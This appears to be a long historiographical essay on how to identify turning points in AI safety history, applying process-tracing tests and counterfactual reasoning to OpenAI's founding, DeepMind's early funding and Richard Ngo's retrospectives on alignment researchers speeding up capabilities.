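The effect of the number of candidates probably does transfer to AI. Someone asked in December 2015 whether historians would write about OpenAI or another new technology company, picked at random, would probably have chosen OpenAI. Picking it out from thousands of new companies, papers and conferences would have been much harder. The same difficulty applies in 2026, when AI companies have announced pauses, accords and security incidents every few weeks. A commentator who calls each of these a turning point will probably be wrong about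 most of them, even if the commentator is much better than chance.

Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, analysed State Department cables from the 1970s for signs of the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They dispute the common assumption that every intelligence failure had warning signs that somebody ignored. A critic who searches OpenAI's early emails for the moment when the founders should have known better makes a similar assumption.

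### Tests for a causal chain

Records are more useful for testing a specific causal claim than for ranking events by importance. To test a claim by process tracing, the historian splits it into steps, works out which traces each step should have left, and looks for them. Mahoney (2012) explains the main tests in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*.

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing does not confirm it. For example, if *Superintelligence* first made Musk worry about AI, he cannot have been worried before he knew of the book or its arguments. A smoking-gun test relies on evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as a private note from 2015 in which Altman wrote that Bostrom's book had persuaded him to start a laboratory. Finding such a note would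 practically confirm the claim, but failing to find one would not rule it out. Most historical evidence is what Mahoney calls a straw in the wind, which is weaker than either and only makes a claim somewhat more or less likely.

He adds that some tests are harder than others. Passing a hoop test is weak evidence for a claim if nearly any claim would pass, and stronger evidence if the trace is rare. Failing a smoking-gun test counts against a claim if events of that kind usually leave the trace. The table illustrates these ideas with invented numbers. The historian in the example starts out 50 per cent confident in a claim and updates by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

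| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance of the trace if it is false | Confidence if the trace turns up | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hoop | 100% | 90% | 53% | 0% |
| Hard hoop | 100% | 20% | 83% | 0% |
| Smoking gun, rarely left behind | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Smoking gun, usually left behind | 80% | 1% | 99% | 17% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

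Weak evidence can add up. Three independent straws of the strength shown in the table would raise the historian's confidence from 50 to 77 per cent. Three emails that the same lawyer picked to make the same argument are not independent, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

Showing that two events happened in the right order is easier than showing that one was necessary for the other. Mahoney recommends looking for a step in between. If the outcome could not have happened without that step, and the step could not have happened without the proposed cause, then the cause was necessary for the outcome. Historians can often judge these two links more easily than the direct link from cause to outcome, because the events in each are closer together.

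### From concern about AI to OpenAI

As part of a wider argument about the field's mistakes, Ngo claims that concern about AI risk, spread by *Superintelligence* and the early conferences, led to OpenAI. This is true only if the book or the conferences made the founders more worried, and that worry led them to start a laboratory they would not otherwise have started.

Documents from the time show that the book and the conferences reached Musk and Altman. Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, within weeks of its publication, and in October he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". In January 2015 he attended the Puerto Rico conference, and he gave $10 million for research grants that its organisers awarded. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. According to Timelines Wiki, he wrote on his blog on 25 February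 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He recommended *Superintelligence* in the same post.

The book's effect on either man's thinking is less clear and has to be inferred. Musk told CNBC in June 2014, before the book came out, that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might turn out to be dangerous. The claim that the book started his worry therefore fails a hoop test. The book and the people he met in Puerto Rico may still have strengthened the worry or made it respectable to act on. The timing fits for Altman, but he may have recommended the book because he already agreed with it.

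Documents from 2015 link the worry about AI quite closely to the plan for a laboratory. On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, in which a foundation would own the technology, five people would govern it and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it. The exchange was Exhibit 5 at the trial, according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

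The emails fall short of a smoking gun because an ambitious Altman with no fear of AI might have made much the same proposal to Musk, who was rich and had been warning the public about AI for months. This reading is less likely given Altman's blog post from February, which expressed the same worry three months before he asked Musk for anything. His plan that November also counts against it. He proposed letting the board block the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and mentioning this in the researchers' contracts. Such rules could restrict the company later, so they are better evidence than praise for safety. On balance, the link is well supported for Altman, though the emails do not prove it.

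The emails show much more concern about who would control AI than about whether anyone could control it. Altman wanted to build it before Google did. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because of its philosophy of "one mind to rule the world". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the companies run by Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. Bostrom's book is mainly about AI that escapes everyone's control. Its argument gives a reason to fear AI in general, but it supports starting a rival laboratory only if one also believes that the rival would be more careful, or that AI is safer when control of it is widely shared.

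None of the published emails from 2015 mentions *Superintelligence* or the Puerto Rico conference. This absence is weak evidence, because the emails have a five-month gap and the lawyers who selected them were looking for something else. The founders knew of arguments like the book's soon after the launch. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the published version sent Musk a blog post that questioned whether AI should be open, and warned him that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded this, and within an hour Sutskever accurately summarised the objection: if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware.

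In court, Musk gave a different explanation. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's existence to a single insult, when Page called him a "specieist" for caring more about humans than about machines. A hoop test applies to this explanation too, because the quarrel must have come before the plan to have caused it. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, but The New York Times places it at one in July 2015. If the newspaper is right, Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had accepted the plan, so the quarrel cannot have started the project. If Isaacson is right, the explanation passes the test, but Musk did not help to start a laboratory until almost two years later, after an email from someone else. The insult may still have been one of several reasons for his distrust of Google.

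We still need to ask whether the founders would have started OpenAI without their worry. Following Mahoney's advice, we can treat Musk's support as the step between the worry and the founding, and ask first whether OpenAI needed it. On 22 November 2015 he told Brockman that they should announce $1 billion instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually gave less than $45 million by OpenAI's count, while other donors gave more than $90 million. On those figures, his money alone looks replaceable.

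Musk's name and effort may have been harder to replace. In June 2015 Altman had told him that even his public support would help with recruitment. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Sutskever gave his final answer only that day. Recruits accepted less money than they could have earned elsewhere. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year plus stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. Altman thought that the mission motivated them. Some may have cared more about publishing freely or working with Sutskever, so the pay figures are only weak evidence for his view.

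The other half of the argument is that Musk would not have supported OpenAI without his fear of AI. This is plausible, since he said so repeatedly and had already paid for safety research. But he also distrusted Google and had businesses that could use AI, and according to OpenAI, he later tried to make it part of Tesla. No document from 2015 shows how much each motive mattered, so the claim that concern about AI was necessary for OpenAI remains an inference. The founders' emails also cannot show whether somebody else would have founded a similar company anyway.

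### The introduction to Peter Thiel

DeepMind's founding is a smaller case, in which the meeting is not in doubt. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in *The Infinity Machine*, for which he talked with Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. In the retelling in *Book Review*, a Substack post, Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the annual conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel, who invested in DeepMind.

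Interviews can recover things that people never wrote down, such as who introduced whom at a party. But Hassabis was speaking after DeepMind had become one of the world's leading AI laboratories, which makes an early meeting seem more important than it may have been at the time. The conference programme from August 2010 was written before that success. It lists Hassabis and Legg as speakers, which is consistent with Mallaby's account but only weakly supports it. It doesn't show what Thiel thought of them or why his firm invested.

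The introduction looks less decisive than the story suggests. Legg had already won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel helped to fund the institute and host the conference, and both founders were on its programme. If Yudkowsky had been ill that weekend, they could probably have reached Thiel another way. Thiel may not even have been the person who mattered most. Luke Nosek, his partner at the investment firm Founders Fund, reportedly drove the investment and later sat on DeepMind's board. In that case the introduction gave the founders access, and anyone who calls it decisive needs to explain what Nosek would have done without it.

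Thiel's money may have been harder for DeepMind to replace than Yudkowsky's introduction. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because building human-level AI was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had given up on investing more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. If few other investors would have funded the company in 2010, his firm's decision could have been critical for its first two years, whoever arranged the meeting. Letters in which other investors turned DeepMind down that year would therefore be better evidence that the investment mattered than more proof that Yudkowsky made the introduction.

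## Retrospectives by participants and outside observers

Participants can later explain some things that documents rarely show, such as why somebody joined an AI company or what colleagues there said to each other about its plans. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, does so at length in *What just happened*, a series he began publishing in 2026. The first post covers the field's early ideas and its search for allies, and the second covers what alignment researchers did at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He announced three more, on the attempt to win over academics, the fear of speaking out, and the mistakes the field may be about to repeat.

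Ngo thinks the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly achieved the reverse. He calls this tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". He argues that people who keep defeating their own plans shouldn't be trusted with great power, though he doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. His history therefore has to show that alignment researchers pushed capabilities forward, but not that the world is worse off.

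### From science to engineering and influence

In Ngo's account, the field began as an attempt at science. Its early members gathered on LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. Some worked on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and reason about the world. They hoped to find a few concepts that, like Newton's mechanics, would hold far beyond the cases in which people had tested them. Ngo thinks only theories of this kind could be relied on for a superintelligence, which will differ greatly from anything that can be tested now. He thinks researchers who merely improve today's systems should expect most of their effect on the future to be accidental.

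He contrasts this with a remark by one of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers, who told him that the best way to follow the company's alignment progress was to use its chatbot, Claude, and see how aligned it was.

Much of the argument for the change came from Paul Christiano. He thought people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he called this "prosaic" AI. Ngo concedes that events have supported both this forecast and Christiano's view that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. But a correct forecast of how companies will build AI does not show that similar engineering will control it. Ngo thinks Christiano overlooked a third possibility, in which companies build AI by ordinary engineering and researchers align it with a deeper theory of intelligence.

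One commenter replied that engineering often has to come before science, since people built steam engines more than a century before they had a science of thermodynamics. Another pointed out that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. Both are right about steam, and the example only partly supports Ngo. Theorists may have needed working language models to study before they could make much progress, but they wouldn't have had to build the models themselves.

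Ngo blames prestige for much of the field's change of direction. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. By his own later account, the most important evidence about MIRI was its lack of impressive endorsements. Ngo criticises Karnofsky for continuing to use prestige as his guide even after the reception of *Superintelligence* had changed his mind. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, for $500,000. At around the same time it gave about ten times as much to a new centre run by Stuart Russell, a well-known professor of computer science. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on these grants, explained that MIRI's research "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy was deferring to the wrong people, because most of those researchers did not yet take the risk seriously.

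This part of his case depends little on his memory, because the amounts and Dewey's explanation are on record. The claim that outreach to famous people brought in worse thinkers is much harder to check. Ngo thinks a Harry Potter story Yudkowsky published online was far better at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment, but he gives no figures.

Ngo had made some of these criticisms before he started the sequence. In February, Ngo (2026) wrote in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that Open Philanthropy and others, including his earlier self, had made a significant mistake by pushing hard for the field to engage with the concepts of mainstream machine learning.

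### Was the early institute any wiser?

Wei Dai, an early LessWrong contributor, thinks Ngo is too kind to the people who lost out. He writes that for years MIRI planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. More money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan.

Ngo asked how Wei Dai knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai replied that MIRI had stated a plan around 2013 and did not clearly retract it until much later. He also cited a conversation some time after 2016 with a woman who had worked there from 2015 to 2017, who told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards human-level AI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI meant for particular tasks. This is thin evidence for what MIRI intended in 2016 specifically, but it partly convinced Ngo. In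 the second post, Ngo says his understanding is that MIRI had tried to justify building AI itself, and he refers readers to Wei Dai's comment.

He still defends MIRI by arguing that its plan would have failed safely. The first step was to solve the theory, and if MIRI never managed that, nothing dangerous would follow. This does distinguish the plan from training ever larger models.

If Wei Dai is right, the field's strategy was already poor before money and prestige arrived, so the search for a turning point between 2014 and 2017 may be misguided. Wei Dai attributes the poor strategy to humans being very bad at strategy and philosophy in general. Even if true, that would apply equally to every group in every decade, so it cannot explain why this field changed when it did.

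### What alignment researchers did at three companies

The second post of *What just happened* argues that alignment researchers helped all three leading companies build large language models and gave safety as their reason.

Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed to build larger versions of the company's first language model. The journalist Karen Hao quotes him in *Empire of AI* (2025) as telling her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation with people about human values. His colleague Geoffrey Irving gives a similar account in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. The team had struggled to make language models obey instructions, so they decided to make the models stronger. Amodei then led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips.

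Ngo also traces ChatGPT to a project that some researchers had joined for the sake of alignment. In 2021 John Schulman was working at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training were already in place. That description is second-hand, but someone with access to OpenAI's code could check it. How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is a separate dispute.

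DeepMind's leaders doubted that a system could become intelligent by learning from text alone. Most of the company's work towards human-level AI used simulated worlds, and one team spent some time on a huge one where agents would hunt and eat each other. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had trained models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, the largest it had announced. He couldn't reveal this, but he told his new colleagues that they needed to improve. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, recalls expecting RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he now says a real chatbot needed it.

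Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), is better evidence than any of these recollections because it records the team's reasons at the time. They wanted to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The paper argues that alignment researchers once had an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, since no general and highly capable AI existed, and that large language models had removed this excuse. As Ngo points out, the team had to build the assistant before they could align it, and it became the predecessor of Claude.

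These cases show that people who cared about alignment did important work on language models, and that safety was among the reasons they gave. Ngo doubts that all of them were sincere. People at DeepMind had argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Yet researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models, which Ngo treats as significant evidence that they did not mean what they said. But they may have thought that a little reinforcement learning was acceptable if it produced a model that followed instructions. Irving later left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He explained that, in his view, safety work inside companies also speeds up AI. He wrote that he often thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct but found them "uneasy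 to live in day to day", which reads more like honest doubt than pretence.

### One event or a repeated mistake?

Ngo thinks the founding of OpenAI, the grant to it and the release of ChatGPT all came from the habit of treating an outcome as inevitable and then helping to bring it about, which he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". He doesn't single out any of the three as the moment when things went wrong, though he calls the release of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

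His best example is the argument about overhangs, which are stocks of a resource, such as chips, that AI developers could use but haven't yet. Progress might jump dangerously when they start using them. Several people therefore argued that it was safer to speed up AI now, so that fewer easy gains would remain for later. Christiano made this argument for investing more in language models, and others made it for algorithms or for public understanding of what AI can do. Each assumed that something else would limit progress. Ngo observes that once people have found reasons to speed up every input, no input is left to limit progress.

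Sam Altman also argued, in conversation with Ngo in 2022 or 2023 and in a blog post, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of chips. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories, which would make that overhang larger, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The plan does contradict the argument, but Altman could have changed his mind, and knowing about the plan may affect how Ngo remembers the conversation.

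A pattern is harder to test than an event, because almost any decision can be made to fit it afterwards. One commenter questioned whether Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk belongs in the pattern, arguing that Altman saw a chance to gain power and took it, and made no mistake about inevitability. Ngo also thinks many of Altman's instincts were about power, so the two explanations overlap, but faulty reasoning is the cause only in Ngo's.

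The three companies did not go down the same path independently, which weakens them as evidence for a pattern. Irving took his experience from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who worked on similar methods, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. A historian could accept nearly all of Ngo's evidence and still propose a turning point: the few years in which a small group at OpenAI decided that alignment research needed larger language models, an idea that then spread as people changed jobs.

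The next few years may help decide between these readings. Ngo names four current strategies that he expects to repeat the old mistake, including building AI systems to do alignment research and the trust that many people place in Anthropic. If automated alignment researchers mainly speed up AI development, his prediction about them will have been right, but if they mainly improve safety, he will have to explain why the pattern did not hold.

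### Could the field have done better?

Calling something a mistake implies that a better choice was available, which several readers doubted. One argued that the whole history Ngo describes has a simpler explanation. In this reader's view, capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, and anyone who draws attention to powerful AI will inspire some people to race towards it. If both are true, a wiser field might have ended up with much the same ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress. The commenter who asked Ngo to imagine a world without public alignment research had a similar doubt.

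This reply is strong against the claim that the field as a whole could have succeeded, but weaker against Ngo's criticisms of particular choices. Even if advancing capabilities is easier than advancing alignment, nobody had to do it. MIRI, for example, stopped publishing much of its research because it worried that the research might speed up AI.

Another reader's post interprets Ngo as saying that people chose badly because they underestimated their power, and argues that they may have had little power to begin with. The reader counts six struggles over OpenAI's direction, from Musk's departure in 2018 to the campaign against turning the company into an ordinary business, and thinks the side that cared about safety won only two. The reader also doubts that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could have slowed down by agreement among themselves, because their lead was small. On an index that combines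 many tests of AI systems, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and a year later a model from Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3. An agreement would have had to include Meta and xAI, or let its members keep up with them.

But the figures from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about 2019, when few organisations were trying to build very large language models and a handful of people could make more difference. The field's members may have had their greatest influence around that time, without much reason to notice it.

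A researcher at ACS, a small group that studies how AI agents interact, raised a different difficulty in a comment on *What just happened*. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write out their thoughts. The researchers considered these ideas obvious, wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. They then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter thinks a version of ACS that had pursued the ideas would probably have become larger and more famous. Holding back therefore puts the people who do it at a disadvantage, and nobody gives them credit.

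The comment also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI. His stand was prominent because he had worked there. Someone who had the foresight not to join would have had no resignation to announce, and hardly anyone would have heard of them.

### Judging a plan from 2024

Ngo compares the field with what its founders hoped for. *Have we already lost?*, a series of three posts from April 2026, uses a more recent standard, the AI safety community's plan as its author understood it in 2024. It then asks whether the community has passed the point of no return, defined as the point after which disaster from AI is both likely and effectively outside the community's control. This definition is stricter than Kokotajlo's, which requires only that people have lost most of their chance to reduce the risk.

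*Have we already lost?* answers no, but says the situation looks much worse than it did two years earlier, partly because of what has happened to many governance and policy plans. Its third part gives reasons for optimism. The distinction between a setback and a final defeat is useful, and Ngo makes a similar one. He thinks the future of AI alignment is still undecided and that the field's main obstacle is its failure to learn from its past.

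A plan is also a good standard in principle, because a historian can check which of its steps failed. But the author wrote down the 2024 plan in 2026, already knowing what had gone wrong, and may misremember it, just as the students misremembered their forecasts about Nixon. Strategy documents that organisations wrote in 2024 would be a safer standard. The verdict also predates the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's training pause, which could support either a gloomier verdict or a more hopeful one.

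### What other histories choose

Academic and journalistic histories select different causes. Burden et al. emphasise *Superintelligence* and deep learning. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), focus more on how a community produces and spreads its beliefs. They studied its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their account, overlapping groups with shared ideas about effective altruism and existential risk gradually merged into one community and sent members into companies, universities and policy organisations, with no decisive event.

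In 2024 the research organisation FAR AI published a series for which Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts. When asked what mistakes the movement had made, they mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, putting people off with strange or extreme views, supporting the leading AI companies and neglecting policy. Some may have changed their minds since.

| Account | What changed the field or the pace of AI | Place of OpenAI's founding |
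|---|---|---|
| Burden et al. (2023) | *Superintelligence* and deep learning | Does not begin a new period |
| Ahmed and colleagues (2024) | Several communities gradually merging | Not the basis of the explanation |
| FAR AI interviews (2024) | Several mistakes, mostly without dates | Some criticism of support for leading companies |
| Hao (2025) | OpenAI's vision, money and leadership | Central |
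| Mallaby (2026) | The scaling-up of GPT-2 | Comes before the event he calls the start of the race |
| *What just happened* (2026) | A repeated mistake in reasoning, and the pull of prestige | One example of the mistake |
| *Have we already lost?* (2026) | The fate of a plan from 2024 | Earlier than the period it covers |

Some of these differences arise because Hao and Mallaby want to explain a race between companies rather than the growth of a field. Ngo and the experts interviewed in 2024 disagree more deeply, because they are judging the same people. Some of the experts thought the field had trusted too much in theory and kept too much to itself, while Ngo thinks it gave up on theory and tried too hard to please outsiders. Both could be right about different years or different parts of the field. But a reader looking for a lesson would get opposite advice, and the retrospectives alone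 cannot show which advice is better.

Hao makes the boldest causal claim, that the race to build enormous models "could only ever have arisen from" OpenAI. Ngo disagrees, because computing power was becoming cheaper and somebody else would eventually have built large language models. His argument also limits his own claim about alignment researchers. If language models were coming anyway, these researchers could have changed only when the models arrived and who built them, even if Ngo is right to hold the researchers responsible for taking part.

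### Where testimony goes wrong

People tend to overestimate what their own group has contributed. In *Collective Narcissism* (2018), Adam Putnam and colleagues asked Americans what percentage of US history their home state was responsible for. The average answers for the 50 states added up to about 900 per cent. People know their own state's history best, so more examples of its importance come to mind. Nobody has run a similar survey about AI, but alignment researchers, chip designers and university scientists could easily claim more than 100 per cent of recent progress between them.

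People can exaggerate blame in the same way as credit. The claim that alignment researchers were among the biggest forces behind AI progress is an accusation, but it also implies that they were very important. Ngo recommends erring toward overestimating one's own influence. He argues that underestimating it is the more serious error, because one's actions then matter more than one thought. That rule is sensible for someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI company, but a historian who followed it would systematically exaggerate the researchers' influence.

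Ngo points out that two outsiders, Hao and Mallaby, both noticed that arguments about safety had backfired. Their agreement is some evidence for this, but it would be stronger if they had used separate sources. Hao interviewed Amodei and Mallaby interviewed Irving, so both drew partly on the same small group as Ngo.

Self-justification is a more familiar problem. Ngo finds Christiano's written defence of his own work on RLHF too defensive to be a neutral assessment. People who criticise their own past views also have something to defend, because their story is more persuasive if the old beliefs look foolish. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's present interests. An early contributor to agent foundations, credited for a result in a well-known paper in that area, commented that he saw little connection between the subject and the AI systems companies are now developing.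 He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. He still loves doing it, so he had no obvious reason to play down its usefulness.

Current disputes can also influence how people describe past events. Ngo describes the aim of Anthropic's early papers on making models "harmless" as partly "ideological control". His examples, about gender bias and gay marriage, do come from that research, but he interprets them in light of later arguments about political bias in AI models and censorship on social media. To show that Anthropic's researchers had a political aim, he would need something they wrote or said at the time.

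People can also fill gaps in their memory with what their theory predicts. Ngo admits that he doesn't clearly remember whether or how the ChatGPT team justified the launch on safety grounds. He expects they reasoned that someone else would do it if they didn't. His theory predicts this reasoning, so his guess is not further evidence for the theory.

The most serious gap in these retrospectives may be the people who have stayed silent. According to Ngo, almost none of the others who most influenced the field, such as Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have published a retrospective of their own choices. Some people were bound to silence by contract. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The company then said it would release former employees from these terms,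 but not all of those who had kept quiet for years started talking. People who left the field have even less reason to write its history.

### What insiders can add

Participants know about disagreements that never became public. Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling that he says set off the race, meaning GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it. Christiano has an interest in saying so, but his denial is at least a reason for historians to look for internal messages from 2018 and 2019 before assuming that the safety researchers agreed.

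Insiders also know of documents that outsiders would not think to ask for. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long, unreleased paper arguing that adding computing power would be enough for great progress. In a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team, Leike predicted human-level AI in about six years. Ngo remembers that hardly anyone else at DeepMind, apart from co-founder Shane Legg, was sympathetic to this view. If the paper and the slides from the talk still exist, they would show who expected scaling to work before GPT-3 made it look obvious. They would also show where Amodei and Leike were wrong, since Ngo notes that both expected human-level AI to have arrived by now.

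Outsiders can miss arguments that are common within a field. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay by a critic, claims that people who want to slow AI down cannot explain why going slower would lead to more care, apart from Yudkowsky's plan to wait until humans have become more intelligent. But a commenter on Ngo's first post gave another explanation, though the critic might find it unconvincing. The commenter argued that some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last, so extra years help in a way that extra researchers do not.

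Publishing a retrospective lets other participants correct it. Ngo had not shown his posts to most of the people he discusses, but he invited corrections and has made some. After receiving further evidence, he withdrew his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size and computing power. He also added that DeepMind's founders had been introduced to Peter Thiel, but only after reading about it in Mallaby's book. Readers are more likely to catch mistakes about who did what than mistakes about causes.

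Ngo found one correction to his own story in the forum's records. While writing the second post, he looked again at an old post by Adam Shimi about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and discovered that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid at the time that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. The vote is a small piece of evidence, but it dates from before he changed his mind, and he had apparently forgotten it.

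## Estimates of what would have happened otherwise

In 2023, two people with long experience of AI safety estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Paul Christiano thought one to four weeks, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought two to four months. No document could settle the question, because the answer depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. But some accounts of what would have happened are more believable than others, and political scientists have proposed rules for judging them.

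### Rules for a usable counterfactual

In 1991 the political scientist James Fearon argued that scholars who explain single cases usually rely on counterfactuals, so they should state them openly and defend them. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out standards for doing so in a book on thought experiments about world politics.

An estimate has to specify exactly what would have been different. "If there had been no ChatGPT" could mean that OpenAI waited for its next model, GPT-4, that it launched a chatbot trained without RLHF, or that it was never founded. Christiano and Habryka switched between a delayed launch and a chatbot without RLHF during part of their exchange, which made their disagreement look larger than it was.

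The counterfactual should also change as little history as possible. A few people at OpenAI could have decided to delay ChatGPT until the spring. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, and *What just happened* credits it for this. A world without RLHF requires a much larger change, because researchers at several companies would have had to give up the idea over several years.

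Everything else in the imagined world must be compatible with the change. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have done by 1890 without railways, and suggested that inventors might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that whatever stopped people from inventing railways would probably have stopped them from inventing cars too. Similarly, someone who imagines that no company cared enough about chatbots to develop RLHF cannot also assume that companies would have rushed to sell chatbots.

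Finally, a good counterfactual has implications that people can check. If other companies would soon have released something like ChatGPT, their papers and plans from 2022 should show them getting close. Fearon also advised keeping the imagined change close to its supposed effect, because errors build up over a long chain of events. By that standard, an estimate of how ChatGPT affected investment in 2023 deserves more trust than an estimate of how it affected the arrival date of advanced AI.

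### The case that somebody else would have done it

A counterfactual can follow all these rules and still overrate an event, because somebody else may have been about to do the same thing. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, someone will probably put them together. If so, removing one inventor would change who made the invention and perhaps when.

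AI has at least one similar case. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, became common in 2022. According to *What just happened*, a researcher known as Janus knew of it more than a year earlier and chose not to publicise it for fear of speeding up capabilities, but others found it anyway.

In *The Uses of Counter-Factual History* (2004), the sociologist Collins argues that people who name turning points rely on assumptions about general causes without noticing. To say what would have happened without an event, they need a theory of what drives history. Most assume that everything would have stayed as it was.

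Collins's main example is the Teutoburg Forest, where German tribes destroyed a Roman army in AD 9. Popular histories claim that a Roman victory would have made Germany a permanent part of the empire. Collins replies that even if Rome had won, it would probably have lost another battle within a few decades, because it was sending armies further and further from home at growing cost.

Collins makes the same argument about individuals. Germany had many armed right-wing groups after 1918, and he thinks they would have united behind some other leader if Hitler had died in the First World War. Decisions also have causes. People who imagine China colonising Europe often cite the Chinese emperor's decision to recall the admiral Cheng Ho's fleet in the fifteenth century. Collins points out that the fleet cost more than the state could afford, so a later emperor would probably have recalled it.

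Collins cites Brian Lowe's count of 500 books about turning points. Of these, 32 per cent were about wars and battles, 25 per cent about elections and other political decisions, 15 per cent about the lives or deaths of famous individuals, and only 7 per cent about a technology. Collins finds no prominent claims about broad economic change. He thinks people know too much about rival firms and simultaneous inventions to believe that the modern economy depended on one person. The same reasoning weakens claims about AI safety when writers describe the founding of OpenAI as they would a fateful political decision, because OpenAI was founded in a competitive industry, where someone else is unusually likely to have done much the same thing.

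Still, there are good reasons not to apply the objection to every case. A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out those that only one person made, so it cannot show how common replacements are. Collins also estimates, from changes in political borders, that a single event can divert history for about 30 to 50 years before the general causes prevail again. On this estimate, a German victory over Britain in 1940 could have shaped the world until about 1980. The history of AI safety since 2000 would fit within a period that long. The estimate may not apply to technology, but it does not show that events in AI safety are unimportant.

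His argument also assumes that history continues long enough for later events to have a similar effect. In the Roman case, there were later battles that Rome could lose. If people lose control of a superintelligent AI, the usual forces may have no opportunity to bring history back to its earlier course. Even when a replacement produces the same kind of result, the specific result may differ. Another right-wing government in Germany, for example, might not have murdered the same people.

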